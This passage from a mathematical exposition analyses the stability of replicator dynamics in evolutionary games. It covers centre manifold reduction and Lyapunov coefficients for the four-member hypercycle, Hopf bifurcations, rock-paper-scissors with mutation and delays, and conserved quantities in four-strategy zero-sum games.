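y' = −βz₁² + 2(α − γ)z₁z₂ + βz₂².

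The equation for y' gives

y' = −αz₁² + (4 − β)z₁z₂ − γz₂².

Matching coefficients yields α = β, γ = −β and 4β = 4 − β, so β = 4/5 and

y = (4/5)(z₁² + z₁z₂ − z₂²) + ….

The series has no cubic terms, because moving every label two places round the ring reverses the signs of z₁ and z₂ but leaves y and the game unchanged. Only even powers remain, so the next terms are of fourth order.

The surface is saddle-shaped. As (z₁, z₂) goes once around the centre, y rises and falls twice, with an amplitude of about 0.89r², where r = √(z₁² + z₂²) is the distance from the centre within the plane. At r = 0.1, y never exceeds about 0.009, but this small deviation from the plane determines whether the centre attracts.

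### Averaging over one rotation

From the equations for z₁ and z₂, the distance r obeys

rr' = z₁z₁' + z₂z₂' = y(2z₁z₂ − z₁² + z₂²) + y²r².

On the centre manifold the last term is of sixth order and does not matter near the centre. With z₁ = r cos θ and z₂ = −r sin θ, the angle θ increases at a rate close to 1, and substituting the formula for y gives

r' = −(4/5)r³(cos 2θ − ½ sin 2θ)(cos 2θ + sin 2θ) + …,

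which simplifies to

r' = −(r³/5)(1 + 3 cos 4θ + sin 4θ) + ….

The bracket changes sign, so r does not fall steadily. It grows during part of every quarter turn, at a rate of up to 0.43r³, and shrinks during the rest. Near the centre r barely changes in a single turn, so we can average over θ. The cosine and sine average to zero, which leaves

r' = −r³/5.

A change of variable removes θ from the cubic term, which makes the averaging exact to this order. The corrected distance ρ = r + r³(3 sin 4θ − cos 4θ)/20 satisfies ρ' = −ρ³/5 plus terms of fifth order, so ρ shrinks to zero from any small starting value. Since r differs from ρ only by a cubic term, it also shrinks to zero. Orbits on the centre manifold therefore spiral in to the centre, and by the reduction theorem so do all nearby orbits.

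The solution is r = r₀/√(1 + 2r₀²t/5), which approaches √(5/(2t)) for large t, whatever the starting distance. A deviation of 0.1 takes about 750 time units, or about 120 rotations, to halve. The next halving takes about 3,000 time units.

### Three ways to treat the fast variable

Setting y to zero removes every nonlinear term from the equations for z₁ and z₂, leaving z₁' = z₂ and z₂' = −z₁, whose orbits are exact circles. All the damping therefore comes from the curvature of the centre manifold.

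Another shortcut, assuming that y adjusts at once to the value where −y + 4z₁z₂ = 0, gives an answer with the wrong sign. The same assumption gave the right answer, y = ax², for the system x' = xy, y' = −y + ax², because x hardly changes while y settles.

| Value used for y | Averaged equation for r | Predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r' = 0 | closed circles |
| 4z₁z₂ | r' = r³ | spiral out |
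| (4/5)(z₁² + z₁z₂ − z₂²) | r' = −r³/5 | spiral in |

The rotation is as fast as the decay of y, so the target moves while y approaches it, and y follows with a delay of about 0.55 time units. The left-hand side of the matching equations, which comes from the chain rule, accounts for this delay. It is as large as the right-hand side when the eigenvalues on the centre manifold are ±i, but when they are zero it is of higher order and one can neglect it at first.

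### The first Lyapunov coefficient

For any equilibrium with one purely imaginary pair of eigenvalues and no others with zero real part, the same procedure gives an averaged equation r' = ℓr³ plus higher-order terms, where ℓ is the first Lyapunov coefficient. If no other eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable when ℓ is negative and unstable when it is positive. If ℓ is zero, either a term of fifth or higher order determines stability or no term does. Rescaling the variables changes the size of ℓ but not its sign.

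Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* gives a formula for the coefficient that carries out the reduction and the averaging together. Write the dynamics near the equilibrium as Jx + ½B(x, x) + ⅙C(x, x, x) + …, where J is the Jacobian, B collects the second derivatives and C the third. Let ±iω be the imaginary pair. Let q be the eigenvector of J for iω, with complex conjugate q̄, and let p be the eigenvector of the transposed Jacobian for −iω, scaled so that ⟨p, q⟩ = 1. (The brackets stand for the product in which the entries of p are conjugated.) Then

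ℓ = (1/2ω) Re[⟨p, C(q, q, q̄)⟩ − 2⟨p, B(q, J⁻¹B(q, q̄))⟩ + ⟨p, B(q̄, (2iωI − J)⁻¹B(q, q))⟩].

The first term is the direct effect of the cubic terms. The other two combine quadratic terms in pairs and include the effect of the centre manifold's curvature.

In the hypercycle, with the variables in the order y, z₁, z₂, the eigenvectors are q = (0, 1, i) and p = (0, 1, i)/2. The first term is zero because the cubic terms all contain y² and q has no y-component. The second term is zero because B(q, q̄) is zero. For the third term, B(q, q) = (8i, 0, 0), and dividing 8i by 2i + 1 gives (16 + 8i)/5. The third term is therefore −(8 + 24i)/5. Its real part is −8/5, so ℓ = −4/5.

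This agrees with the averaged equation. The amplitude in the formula is r/2 for this choice of q, so r' = −r³/5 becomes (r/2)' = −(4/5)(r/2)³.

### The Lyapunov function gives the same rate

The function V provides a separate check. Near the centre,

ln(256V) = −4r² + …,

where the omitted terms are of fourth order or higher on the centre manifold. For the shares 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, the left-hand side is ln 0.96 = −0.0408 and −4r² is −0.04.

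Zeeman's formula gives 4y² as the growth rate of ln V. On the centre manifold, the average of y² over one rotation is (16/25)(1/2 + 1/8)r⁴ = (2/5)r⁴, so ln V grows at an average rate of (8/5)r⁴. The −4r² term in ln V has derivative −8rr', and equating this to the average rate gives r' = −r³/5, as before. The omitted fourth-order terms do not affect this result, because they return almost to their starting values after each rotation.

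### A false cycle in simulations

Such weak damping is easy to lose in a computer simulation. The simplest numerical method, Euler's, moves the state in each step by the step length δ times its current rate of change. This multiplies a deviation in the rotating plane by 1 + iδ or 1 − iδ, whose absolute value √(1 + δ²) exceeds 1. The method therefore adds outward motion at a rate of about δ/2. This outward motion balances the true damping where δ/2 = r²/5, so the simulated population settles on a cycle of radius about √(5δ/2). With δ = 0.01 the radius is about 0.16, and each share swings between roughly 17% and 33%. The cycle is purely an error of the method, and shorter steps shrink it slowly because its radius is proportional to √δ.

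If generations are separate, the cycle is a real feature of the dynamics. *Dynamical effects of loss of cooperation in discrete-time hypercycles* studies a model of this kind, in which the two- and three-member hypercycles settle at a fixed point with all members present, but the four-member hypercycle settles on a closed curve.

### Adding replication errors

The hypercycle so far copies its members perfectly. Puig, Farré and colleagues (2017), in *Bifurcation gaps in asymmetric and high dimensional hypercycles*, describe a model in which copying can fail. A copy is correct with probability Q. Faulty copies join an "error tail", a pool of mutants that replicate but help nobody. In the symmetric version all types replicate at a basic rate a, and each member also replicates at a rate equal to the share of its helper. Members now carry the numbers 1 to 4, with member 4 helping member 1, and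 the mutants' share is xₑ. The equations are

xᵢ' = xᵢ[aQ + Qxᵢ₋₁ − φ],

xₑ' = xₑ(a − φ) + (1 − Q)[x₁(a + x₄) + x₂(a + x₁) + x₃(a + x₂) + x₄(a + x₃)],

where φ = a + x₁x₄ + x₂x₁ + x₃x₂ + x₄x₃ keeps the total at one.

An equilibrium with all members present has four equal shares x*, which satisfy 4x*² − Qx* + a(1 − Q) = 0. *Dynamical Study of the Hypercycle* (Farré Puiggalí, 2015) gives the eigenvalues at the larger root as −Qx*, ±iQx* and Qx* − 8x*². The last is negative except at the critical accuracy where the two roots coincide. Errors therefore do not move the pair ±iQx* off the imaginary axis, so the thesis left the four-member case undecided.

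The product of the members' shares no longer settles the matter, because their total can change. Let u₄ be the deviation of the members' mean share from x*, and let u₃ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4. The logarithm of the product then grows at the rate

(4Q − 32x*)u₄ + 16(u₃² − u₄²).

The first term is positive for some small deviations and negative for others, so the product can fall near the equilibrium. In *Coexistence stability in a four-member hypercycle with error tail*, Farré, Sardanyés, Guillamon and colleagues (2017) report that no Lyapunov function is available for this model. They instead used reduction to the centre manifold to prove that the equilibrium is stable.

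Besides u₃ and u₄, their coordinates are the half-differences between opposite members, u₁ = (x₁ − x₃)/2 and u₂ = (x₂ − x₄)/2, which rotate. Up to second order, and leaving out terms that contain u₄, the equations are

u₁' = −Qx*u₂ − Qu₃(u₁ + u₂),

u₂' = Qx*u₁ + Qu₃(u₂ − u₁),

u₃' = −Qx*u₃ − Qu₁u₂.

The missing terms are too small to matter, because on the centre manifold u₄ is only of fourth order. Matching coefficients as before gives

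u₃ = (u₁² − u₁u₂ − u₂²)/(5x*) + …,

and averaging over a rotation gives, for r = √(u₁² + u₂²),

r' = −(Q/(20x*))r³.

The coefficient is negative for every admissible Q and a, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The following values are for a = 0.5.

| Copying accuracy Q | Share of each member | Share of mutants | Eigenvalues | Averaged equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24.2% | 3.1% | −0.240, −0.230, ±0.240i | r' = −0.204r³ |
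| 0.95 | 20.7% | 17.1% | −0.197, −0.147, ±0.197i | r' = −0.229r³ |
| 0.90 | 12.5% | 50% | −0.113, −0.013, ±0.113i | r' = −0.36r³ |

The equilibrium does not exist below Q ≈ 0.899. The cubic coefficient grows in magnitude from 0.2 at perfect copying accuracy towards 0.4 at the critical accuracy.

Farré and colleagues also conclude that this equilibrium cannot undergo a Hopf bifurcation, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis and a cycle appears. Changing a or Q moves the pair only along the axis.

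Stability is only local in this model, unlike in the hypercycle without errors. The state in which only mutants remain is also always asymptotically stable, because each member's growth rate there is −a(1 − Q), which is negative. At Q = 0.90, four members with equal shares recover from a disturbance if each still has more than 10% of the population, and die out if each has less. This threshold is the smaller root of the equation for x*.

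Errors have a different effect when they turn one member into another. Suppose a fraction m of all new copies in the original game is spread evenly over the four types. The imaginary pair then becomes −m ± (1 − m)i. Any amount of this mutation gives the pair a negative real part, so the linear test is enough. *Dynamics of Small Autocatalytic Reaction Network II* analyses hypercycles with mutation among their members, and there too the four-member ring is exactly at the bifurcation when the mutation rate is zero.

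### A small change in payoffs produces a cycle

Zeeman used the hypercycle to show that matrix games with four strategies can have isolated, attracting cycles. Let each strategy also earn 4ε against the strategy two places further round the ring. The centre remains the only interior equilibrium, and its eigenvalues become −1 + ε and −ε ± i. The product of shares now satisfies

V' = 4V[(1 − ε)y² + 2εr²],

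where r is again √(z₁² + z₂²).

If ε is between 0 and 1, the bracket is positive everywhere except at the centre, which is then an ESS. At ε = 0 the centre is still asymptotically stable but not an ESS. If ε is negative, so that each strategy loses a little against the one opposite, the eigenvalue pair has a positive real part and the centre is unstable.

Combining the new linear term with the cubic one gives

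r' = −εr − r³/5 + ….

For small negative ε this has an equilibrium at r = √(−5ε), which corresponds to an attracting cycle of the full game. The formula for V gives the same radius, because the bracket averages to zero when (2/5)r⁴ = −2εr².

| ε | Radius of the cycle | Range of each share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.071 | 21% to 29% |
| −0.01 | 0.22 | 14% to 36% |

At ε = −0.001, the payoff against the opposite strategy has changed by only 0.004, but each share swings by 3.5 percentage points either way. The cycle also develops slowly, with a deviation of 0.01 taking about 1,950 time units, or some 310 turns, to reach 0.05.

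Zeeman proved that the cycle exists without computing its size. He relied on the stability of the centre at ε = 0, and *Poincaré-Andronov-Hopf Bifurcation*, a set of lecture notes on systems with two variables, starts from the same assumption. By a converse Lyapunov theorem, an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a function that decreases along all nearby orbits. At the critical value, orbits therefore cross a small closed level curve of this function inwards, and they still do so after a sufficiently small change in the equations. If the equilibrium inside the curve now repels nearby orbits, orbits between it and the curve can neither approach it nor leave through the curve. With no other equilibrium in that region, they must approach a cycle. In the hypercycle, this argument applies on the centre manifold.

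As ε becomes more negative, the cycle grows towards the boundary of the tetrahedron, where it approaches the ring of four edges that joins the corners in order. Zeeman compared the cycle's shape to the seam of a tennis ball. This fits the centre manifold, on which y rises and falls twice in each turn. For the chemical model, he suggested that the change from a steady mixture to a small "chemical clock" might be a precursor of the first biological clock.

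Sigmund also reports a 1984 result by de Carvalho that, when the perturbation is small, the cycle attracts every interior population except those on the stable manifold of the centre. In this game, the exceptions are the populations in which opposite strategies are equally common (x₀ = x₂ and x₁ = x₃), so the rotating differences are zero. On that line y' = −(1 − ε)y(1 − y²), and the population returns to the centre.

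The general theorem behind this example, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, concerns a parameter that moves a complex pair of eigenvalues across the imaginary axis. If their real part crosses zero at a non-zero speed and the first Lyapunov coefficient is non-zero at the crossing, a unique small cycle exists on one side of the critical parameter value. If the coefficient is negative, as here, the cycle attracts and surrounds an unstable equilibrium, and the bifurcation is supercritical. If it is positive, the cycle repels and surrounds a stable equilibrium, whose basin of attraction shrinks to nothing as the parameter approaches the critical value. In rock-paper-scissors, the first and all later Lyapunov coefficients are zero, so no such isolated cycle appears.

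### Longer hypercycles

Sigmund notes that the eigenvalues at the interior equilibrium of a hypercycle with n members are the n-th roots of unity other than 1, multiplied by a positive factor. These are evenly spaced points on a circle.

| Members | Eigenvalues, up to a positive factor | Interior equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | asymptotically stable |
| 3 | −0.5 ± 0.87i | asymptotically stable |
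| 4 | −1, ±i | asymptotically stable through cubic effects |
| 5 | −0.81 ± 0.59i, 0.31 ± 0.95i | unstable |
| 6 | −1, −0.5 ± 0.87i, 0.5 ± 0.87i | unstable |

Four is the only length at which linearisation fails. With five or more members there is always a pair with a positive real part.

When Sigmund wrote his survey in 1984, numerical work suggested that these longer hypercycles had an attracting cycle, but nobody had proved it. Hofbauer, Mallet-Paret and Smith (1991), in *Stable periodic solutions for the hypercycle system*, proved it for a broad class of hypercycles. They also showed that, under general conditions, every orbit approaches either an equilibrium or a single periodic orbit, which rules out chaos.

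The members of a longer hypercycle still survive together. Sigmund reports that hypercycles of every length are permanent, meaning that each member's share eventually stays above a positive level that does not depend on the starting state. Each share's long-run average also equals its value at the unstable equilibrium. In a five-member hypercycle, each type therefore averages 20% of the population, although the population never settles at those shares.

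Enough mutation among the members can stabilise the equilibrium of a five-member ring. If a fraction m of copies is spread evenly over the five types, the pair of eigenvalues that makes the equilibrium unstable has a real part proportional to 0.309(1 − m) − m, which becomes negative when m exceeds 0.236. At that threshold, each wrong type receives about 4.7% of the copies. *Dynamics of Small Autocatalytic Reaction Network II* finds a supercritical Hopf bifurcation at the same rate, 0.0472, and attracting cycles at lower rates.

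When errors go to an error tail instead, the five-member ring has no stable equilibrium with all members present, so its survival depends on the cycle. With a basic replication rate of 0.5, Puig and colleagues report that equilibria with all five members exist once the accuracy Q reaches 0.91607, but that the attracting cycle exists only from 0.91614. Between these values the equilibria are unstable and the mutants take over. This gap is wider in longer hypercycles and when the members' basic replication rates differ. A four-member hypercycle has no such gap, because its equilibrium with all members present attracts at every accuracy above the critical one.

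## Rock-paper-scissors: when no higher-order term decides

In the four-strategy hypercycle, the linearisation has a pair of imaginary eigenvalues and does not settle stability, but cubic effects do. In rock-paper-scissors, the cubic effects cancel, and so do those of every higher order.

Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rock, scissors and paper. The winner of an encounter earns 1 and the loser loses L.

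| Payoff to | against rock | against scissors | against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −L |
| Scissors | −L | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −L | 0 |

If L = 1, the game is zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. The average payoff is then always zero, and the replicator equation is

x₀' = x₀(x₁ − x₂), x₁' = x₁(x₂ − x₀), x₂' = x₂(x₀ − x₁).

The only interior equilibrium is the equal mixture. For deviations that sum to zero, the Jacobian there is a third of the payoff matrix, so the eigenvalues are ±i/√3. Small deviations rotate with a period of about 10.9, and the linear test is inconclusive.

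### A conserved product

The growth rates of the three shares are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, which add up to zero. The product V = x₀x₁x₂ therefore never changes. It has its maximum, 1/27, at the equal mixture, and its other level curves in the interior are closed loops around that point. An orbit stays on its loop, which contains no rest point, so it goes round forever.

A population that starts with 50% rock, 25% scissors and 25% paper has V = 1/32, and each share then swings between 19.1% and 50% in every cycle. The equal mixture is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Each share still averages one third over a cycle, the same as in the equal mixture. This is because ln x₀ returns to its starting value after one cycle, so x₁ and x₂ have the same average, and the same argument applies to the other pairs.

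Expanding to higher order cannot change this conclusion. If any Lyapunov coefficient were non-zero, the first non-zero one would make small orbits spiral in or out. These orbits are closed, so the coefficients of all orders are zero. The nonlinear terms only make the larger orbits more triangular and slower.

When L differs from 1, the product changes at the rate

V' = (1 − L)V[1 − 3(x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀)].

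The square bracket is 3/2 times the squared distance to the equal mixture. If losses are smaller than gains, V rises everywhere in the interior except at the equal mixture, so every population with all three strategies converges to that mixture. If losses are larger, V falls towards zero and the population moves out to the boundary, where each strategy in turn almost takes over. Since V always moves in one direction in each case, no cycle exists when L ≠ 1. Zeeman called this a degenerate Hopf bifurcation because all the cycles occur at the critical value, L = 1.

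### The determinant criterion

The three wins and three losses need not be equal. Take any game in which each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, after subtracting a constant from each column to make the diagonal zero. The determinant of the payoff matrix is then the product of the three wins minus the product of the three losses. Zeeman proved that its sign settles everything:

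- If the determinant is positive, the interior equilibrium attracts every interior population.
- If it is negative, the equilibrium repels them all, and they approach the boundary.
- If it is zero, every other interior orbit is closed.

Stability depends on the products of the wins and losses, not on their averages. Suppose rock wins 4 from scissors, scissors win 1 from paper, paper wins 0.2 from rock, and every loser loses 1. The average win is 1.73, above the average loss of 1, but the determinant is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the equilibrium, with 45% rock, 11% scissors and 44% paper, is unstable.

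The eigenvalues agree with the criterion. With a zero diagonal, the full three-coordinate Jacobian has trace −2m, where m is the average payoff at the equilibrium. One eigenvalue is −m, which is irrelevant because its eigenvector points out of the simplex. The other two add up to −m, so each has real part −m/2. In a cyclic game, m is the determinant divided by the sum of the nine cofactors. These are all positive, so m has the same sign as the determinant. In the example, m is about −0.015, and deviations grow at a rate of about 0.008.

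None of this yet explains why the nonlinear effects vanish at the same moment as the linear one. For that Zeeman used a Lyapunov function. He first rescaled the shares to move the equilibrium to the centre, much as the weighted shares do in the hypercycle. The payoff rows then have the form

(0, θ + a₀, θ − a₀), (θ − a₁, 0, θ + a₁), (θ + a₂, θ − a₂, 0),

where the aᵢ are positive and θ has the sign of the determinant. Choose weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ that are proportional to 1/a₀, 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ and add up to one. The function is

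V = (b₀x₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) / (x₀^(b₀) x₁^(b₁) x₂^(b₂)).

This is a weighted arithmetic mean of the shares divided by their weighted geometric mean, so its minimum is 1, at equal shares. Zeeman's calculation gives

V' = −θ [b₀b₁(x₀ − x₁)² + b₁b₂(x₁ − x₂)² + b₂b₀(x₂ − x₀)²] / (x₀^(b₀) x₁^(b₁) x₂^(b₂)).

The same θ fixes the real part of the eigenvalues, which is −θ/3. Once the linear damping disappears, nothing is left at any order.

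Setting θ = 0 and a = (1, 2, 3) gives a game that is not zero-sum, with rows (0, 1, −1), (−2, 0, 2) and (3, −3, 0). The weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The numerator and denominator of V both grow at a rate equal to minus the average payoff, so V is constant and the orbits close. The plain product x₀x₁x₂ is not constant in this game.

### Three-strategy games that are not cyclic

A pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues can also occur in games without the rock-paper-scissors pattern, and Zeeman showed that the Hopf bifurcation is degenerate in those games too. The eigenvalues at the centred equilibrium are (−θ ± √(−ρ))/3, where ρ = a₀a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₂a₀. They are purely imaginary only if θ = 0 and ρ is positive. These conditions can hold even when one of the aᵢ is negative or zero.

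Zeeman's game with two attractors, from the discussion of the ESS, has θ = 1 and a = (5, 4, −2). Setting θ to zero gives the rows (0, 5, −5), (−4, 0, 4) and (−2, 2, 0), with eigenvalues ±i√2/3. The quantity

(10x₂ − 4x₀ − 5x₁) x₀⁴ x₁⁵ / x₂¹⁰

is then constant. Closed orbits fill only the region where 10x₂ exceeds 4x₀ + 5x₁, about 48% of the triangle. From the rest of the interior, populations end up with everyone using the first strategy. Near the equilibrium, though, the picture is the same as in rock-paper-scissors. If one of the aᵢ is zero, Zeeman reached the same conclusion indirectly: slightly altered games on either side have no small cycles, so the cycles must all occur at the critical game.

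### The cycle that Taylor and Jonker predicted

The determinant criterion also applies to the game with the variable payoff α, in which Taylor and Jonker expected a small attracting cycle for α slightly above 3. With a zero diagonal, its rows are (0, 1 − α, 2), (3, 0, −3) and (−1, 4 − α, 0), and the determinant is

3(1 − α) + 6(4 − α) = 9(3 − α).

For α between 1 and 4 the signs are cyclic, as the criterion requires.

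| α | Determinant | Real part of the eigenvalues | Other interior orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | −0.132 | converge to the equilibrium |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | are closed |
| 3.1 | −0.9 | 0.014 | approach the boundary |
| 3.5 | −4.5 | 0.069 | approach the boundary |

There is no cycle just above α = 3, because the equilibrium does not attract at α = 3 itself. Zeeman called the example "computer inspired", and plotted trajectories could mislead because at α = 3.1 a small deviation grows by only about 8% per turn, so a few turns look much like a closed loop.

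The table also shows a limit of the classification by Chen and colleagues, which uses the symmetric matrix B built from the payoffs. They prove that a product of shares is conserved when B is zero, as in the zero-sum game. But B is indefinite in all four rows of the table, meaning that u·Bu takes both signs. Their theorem does not cover this case, which includes attraction, closed orbits and repulsion.

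They wrongly state that some orbits may converge to the equilibrium if B is negative semi-definite but not zero. Their own proof rules this out. When u·Bu is never positive, the product of shares never rises, but it would have to rise to its maximum along any orbit that converges to the equilibrium.

### Mutation separates the linear and cubic effects

Outside the class of matrix games the coincidence breaks down. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, let individuals switch to each of the other two strategies at a rate μ. This adds μ(1 − 3xᵢ) to the equation for xᵢ. The equal mixture remains an equilibrium, with eigenvalues

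(L − 1)/6 − 3μ ± i(1 + L)/(2√3).

If losses exceed gains, the pair is purely imaginary at the critical rate μ = (L − 1)/18. Let r² be half the sum of the squared deviations of the shares from 1/3. Near the critical rate, the averaged equation is

r' = [(L − 1)/6 − 3μ]r − (L − 1)r³ + ….

Without mutation, the linear and cubic coefficients are both zero at L = 1. Mutation changes the linear coefficient but not the cubic one, so the first Lyapunov coefficient at the critical mutation rate is 1 − L, which is negative for L > 1. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable at the critical rate, and the Hopf bifurcation is supercritical.

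With L = 1.2 the critical rate is 1/90, about 0.0111. At that rate the averaged equation is r' = −r³/5, the same as for the hypercycle. At μ = 0.01 the population settles on a cycle with r ≈ 0.13, in which each share swings between roughly 20% and 49%. In Mobilia's simulations with L = 1.225, where the critical rate is 0.0125, the oscillations die out at μ = 0.02 and persist at μ = 0.01 with a period of about 10. At μ = 0.001 each share swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

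Other patterns of mutation have the same effect. In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, Toupo and Strogatz (2015) allowed mutation along only some of the six possible pathways from one strategy to another. They found that if k pathways are open and the equal mixture is still an equilibrium, the critical rate is (L − 1)/(3k). At this rate the two eigenvalues sum to zero, because the game contributes (L − 1)/3 to their sum and each open pathway subtracts μ.

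If the only mutation is from rock to paper, the equilibrium moves, but the critical rate is still (L − 1)/3 to leading order. Mutation from paper to rock gives exactly the same critical curve, although the two equilibria differ. Toupo and Strogatz had no explanation for this.

In all these cases, stable cycles exist for parameters arbitrarily close to the zero-sum game without mutation. Toupo and Strogatz proved this for single mutation pathways and for mutation patterns that preserve the equal mixture, but left the remaining patterns open. They also assumed that adults mutate, and did not analyse the different equations that arise when offspring mutate.

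### Separate generations

The closed orbits also depend on continuous time. Taylor and Jonker considered a population with separate generations, in which each share is multiplied by one plus its payoff and divided by one plus the average payoff. In the zero-sum game, a small deviation from the equal mixture grows by a factor of √(4/3), about 1.15, per generation. If each strategy loses ε against itself, the equal mixture becomes an ESS, with eigenvalues −ε/3 ± i/√3 in continuous time. But with separate generations, the mixture fails the linear test for every positive ε because the population overshoots.

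Mutation can stabilise such a population. In Veller and Rajpaul (2012), *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, individuals meet in random pairs, and the type with the higher payoff in the pair is more likely to be passed on to both offspring. Payoffs between two players of the same type have no effect. Without mutation, the mixed equilibrium of a cyclic game is unstable, and the population eventually moves between three nearly pure states. A supercritical Hopf bifurcation occurs at a critical mutation rate, above which the equilibrium attracts all populations.

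A low mutation rate can balance selection. Suppose that the winning type is passed on with probability 3/4 in each of the three pairings. Selection then multiplies small deviations by √(13/12), about 1.041, in each generation. If each offspring changes type with probability μ, mutation multiplies the deviations by 1 − 3μ/2. The two effects balance when μ is about 2.6%.

### Unequal waiting times

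Varga and Garay (2024), in *Dynamically Unstable ESS in Matrix Games Under Time Constraints*, added a delay after each encounter, during which a player cannot meet anyone else. A strategy's growth then depends on its payoff per unit of time, which is no longer linear in the population shares.

In Varga and Garay's example, a winner earns 2 and a loser loses 1.9, except when the third strategy loses to the first. Only the third strategy has to wait, for σ time units after meeting the first strategy and 2σ after meeting the second. The average search time is 1. The third strategy's loss to the first is (41 − √(9 + 12σ))/20, which is 1.9 at σ = 0 and falls slightly as σ grows. Varga and Garay chose this loss so that playing each strategy with probability 1/3 remains an ESS for every σ from 0 to 1.

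The equilibrium of the corresponding population of pure strategists loses stability as σ rises past (1 + √82)/54, about 0.186. At equilibrium, the active individuals are equally divided among the three strategies, but the whole population is not, because many users of the third strategy are waiting at any moment. At the critical value of σ, the shares of the whole population are 31.5%, 31.5% and 37%, and the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. The Lyapunov coefficient is about −0.064 in Varga and Garay's scaling, so the bifurcation is supercritical and a stable cycle surrounds the unstable equilibrium for σ slightly above the critical value.

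The theorem that every ESS is asymptotically stable therefore does not hold in general when waiting times differ. It still holds with two strategies, but with three it can fail for arbitrarily short waits if the game is close enough to zero-sum. In a second family, where losses are about 2 − s/10 and the waits are s and 2s, the equilibrium is unstable for every s between 0 and 3.

### Four strategies and higher focal values

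In matrix games with four strategies, the Lyapunov coefficients need not vanish all together. Much of what is known about them comes from ecology. Subtract constants from the columns so that the fourth strategy always earns zero, and let yᵢ = xᵢ/x₄. Then

yᵢ' = x₄yᵢ(aᵢ₄ + aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + aᵢ₃y₃).

The factor x₄ affects only the speed along each orbit. Without it, this is the Lotka-Volterra equation for three interacting species, so the two models have the same orbits and the same kinds of equilibria. Ecologists call the successive Lyapunov coefficients focal values. The first is the coefficient of r³, the second of r⁵ and the third of r⁷.

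Josef Hofbauer and Joseph So looked for a short test for a centre, an equilibrium surrounded by closed orbits, in systems of three competing species that replace one another cyclically when rare. They conjectured that an equilibrium with a pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues is a centre if the first focal value is zero and the cycle on the boundary neither attracts nor repels to leading order. They also suggested that a zero second focal value could replace the condition on the boundary cycle. *On a Conjecture for Three-Dimensional Competitive Lotka–Volterra Systems with a Heteroclinic Cycle* (Gyllenberg and Yan, 2009) reports counterexamples to both versions. Some systems meet the original conditions but have a nonzero second focal value, and others have two zero focal values but a boundary cycle that attracts or repels. A calculation that stops at the cubic or fifth-order term can therefore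 leave stability undecided.

Gyllenberg and Yan then present a system that satisfies all these conditions at once but has a positive third focal value, of about 0.00003, which would make the equilibrium unstable. As a game, it has these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Strategy 2 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.25 |
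| Strategy 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| Strategy 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each strategy has a quarter of the population at the equilibrium, and the eigenvalues are −1 and about ±0.153i. But this equilibrium is a centre, so the third focal value must be zero. To see this, let D = 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ − 9x₄. Multiplying out the payoffs gives

D' = −D(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + average payoff),

so the plane D = 0 is invariant, and it is the centre manifold. The logarithm of x₁²x₂⁴x₃³/x₄⁹ changes at the rate −4D, which is zero on this plane. The quantity is therefore conserved there, and since it has a strict maximum at the equilibrium, the orbits around it are closed.

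The reported value is therefore wrong, so the example does not show that the third focal value can be non-zero under these conditions. Computing focal values one by one can prove that an equilibrium is not a centre, but no finite number of zeros proves that it is one, whereas a conserved quantity proves it in a few lines.

### Zero-sum games with four strategies

Conserved quantities also settle the four-strategy version of the zero-sum game. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, consider games in which aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ, possibly after constants have been subtracted from the columns. They ask when all four strategies survive from every interior starting point. If the payoffs are not all zero, this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

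- The determinant (a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃)² is zero.
- Some of the strategies beat one another in a cycle.

The second condition is necessary. If strategy 1 beats all the others and the others tie with one another, the determinant is zero but strategy 1 takes over.

When both conditions hold, the interior equilibria form a line segment, and Yin and colleagues prove that every other interior orbit is periodic. For each equilibrium q on the segment, the product x₁^(q₁)x₂^(q₂)x₃^(q₃)x₄^(q₄) is conserved. Two different equilibria give two conserved products, and in a three-dimensional state space their level surfaces meet in curves. The surfaces cross transversally except at equilibria. An orbit's curve cannot contain an equilibrium, because that equilibrium's product reaches its maximum only there. The curve is therefore a closed loop without rest points, so the orbit is periodic.

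The simplest example is a ring in which each strategy wins 1 from the next and ties with the one opposite:

x₁' = x₁(x₂ − x₄), x₂' = x₂(x₃ − x₁), x₃' = x₃(x₄ − x₂), x₄' = x₄(x₁ − x₃).

The equilibria form the segment x₁ = x₃, x₂ = x₄, and the products x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ are both conserved. Each equilibrium has one zero eigenvalue, in the direction of the segment, and a pair of imaginary eigenvalues. It is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

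Coexistence here is even more fragile than the closed orbits of the three-strategy game. If the stake between strategies 1 and 2 rises from 1 to 1.1, the determinant becomes 0.01 and the interior equilibria disappear. Then x₁x₃ grows at the rate 0.1x₂ and x₂x₄ shrinks at the rate 0.1x₁, so the four strategies can no longer all persist. In three-strategy rock-paper-scissors, a small change in the payoffs moves the interior equilibrium but cannot remove it.

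## Matching pennies: one linearisation, three outcomes

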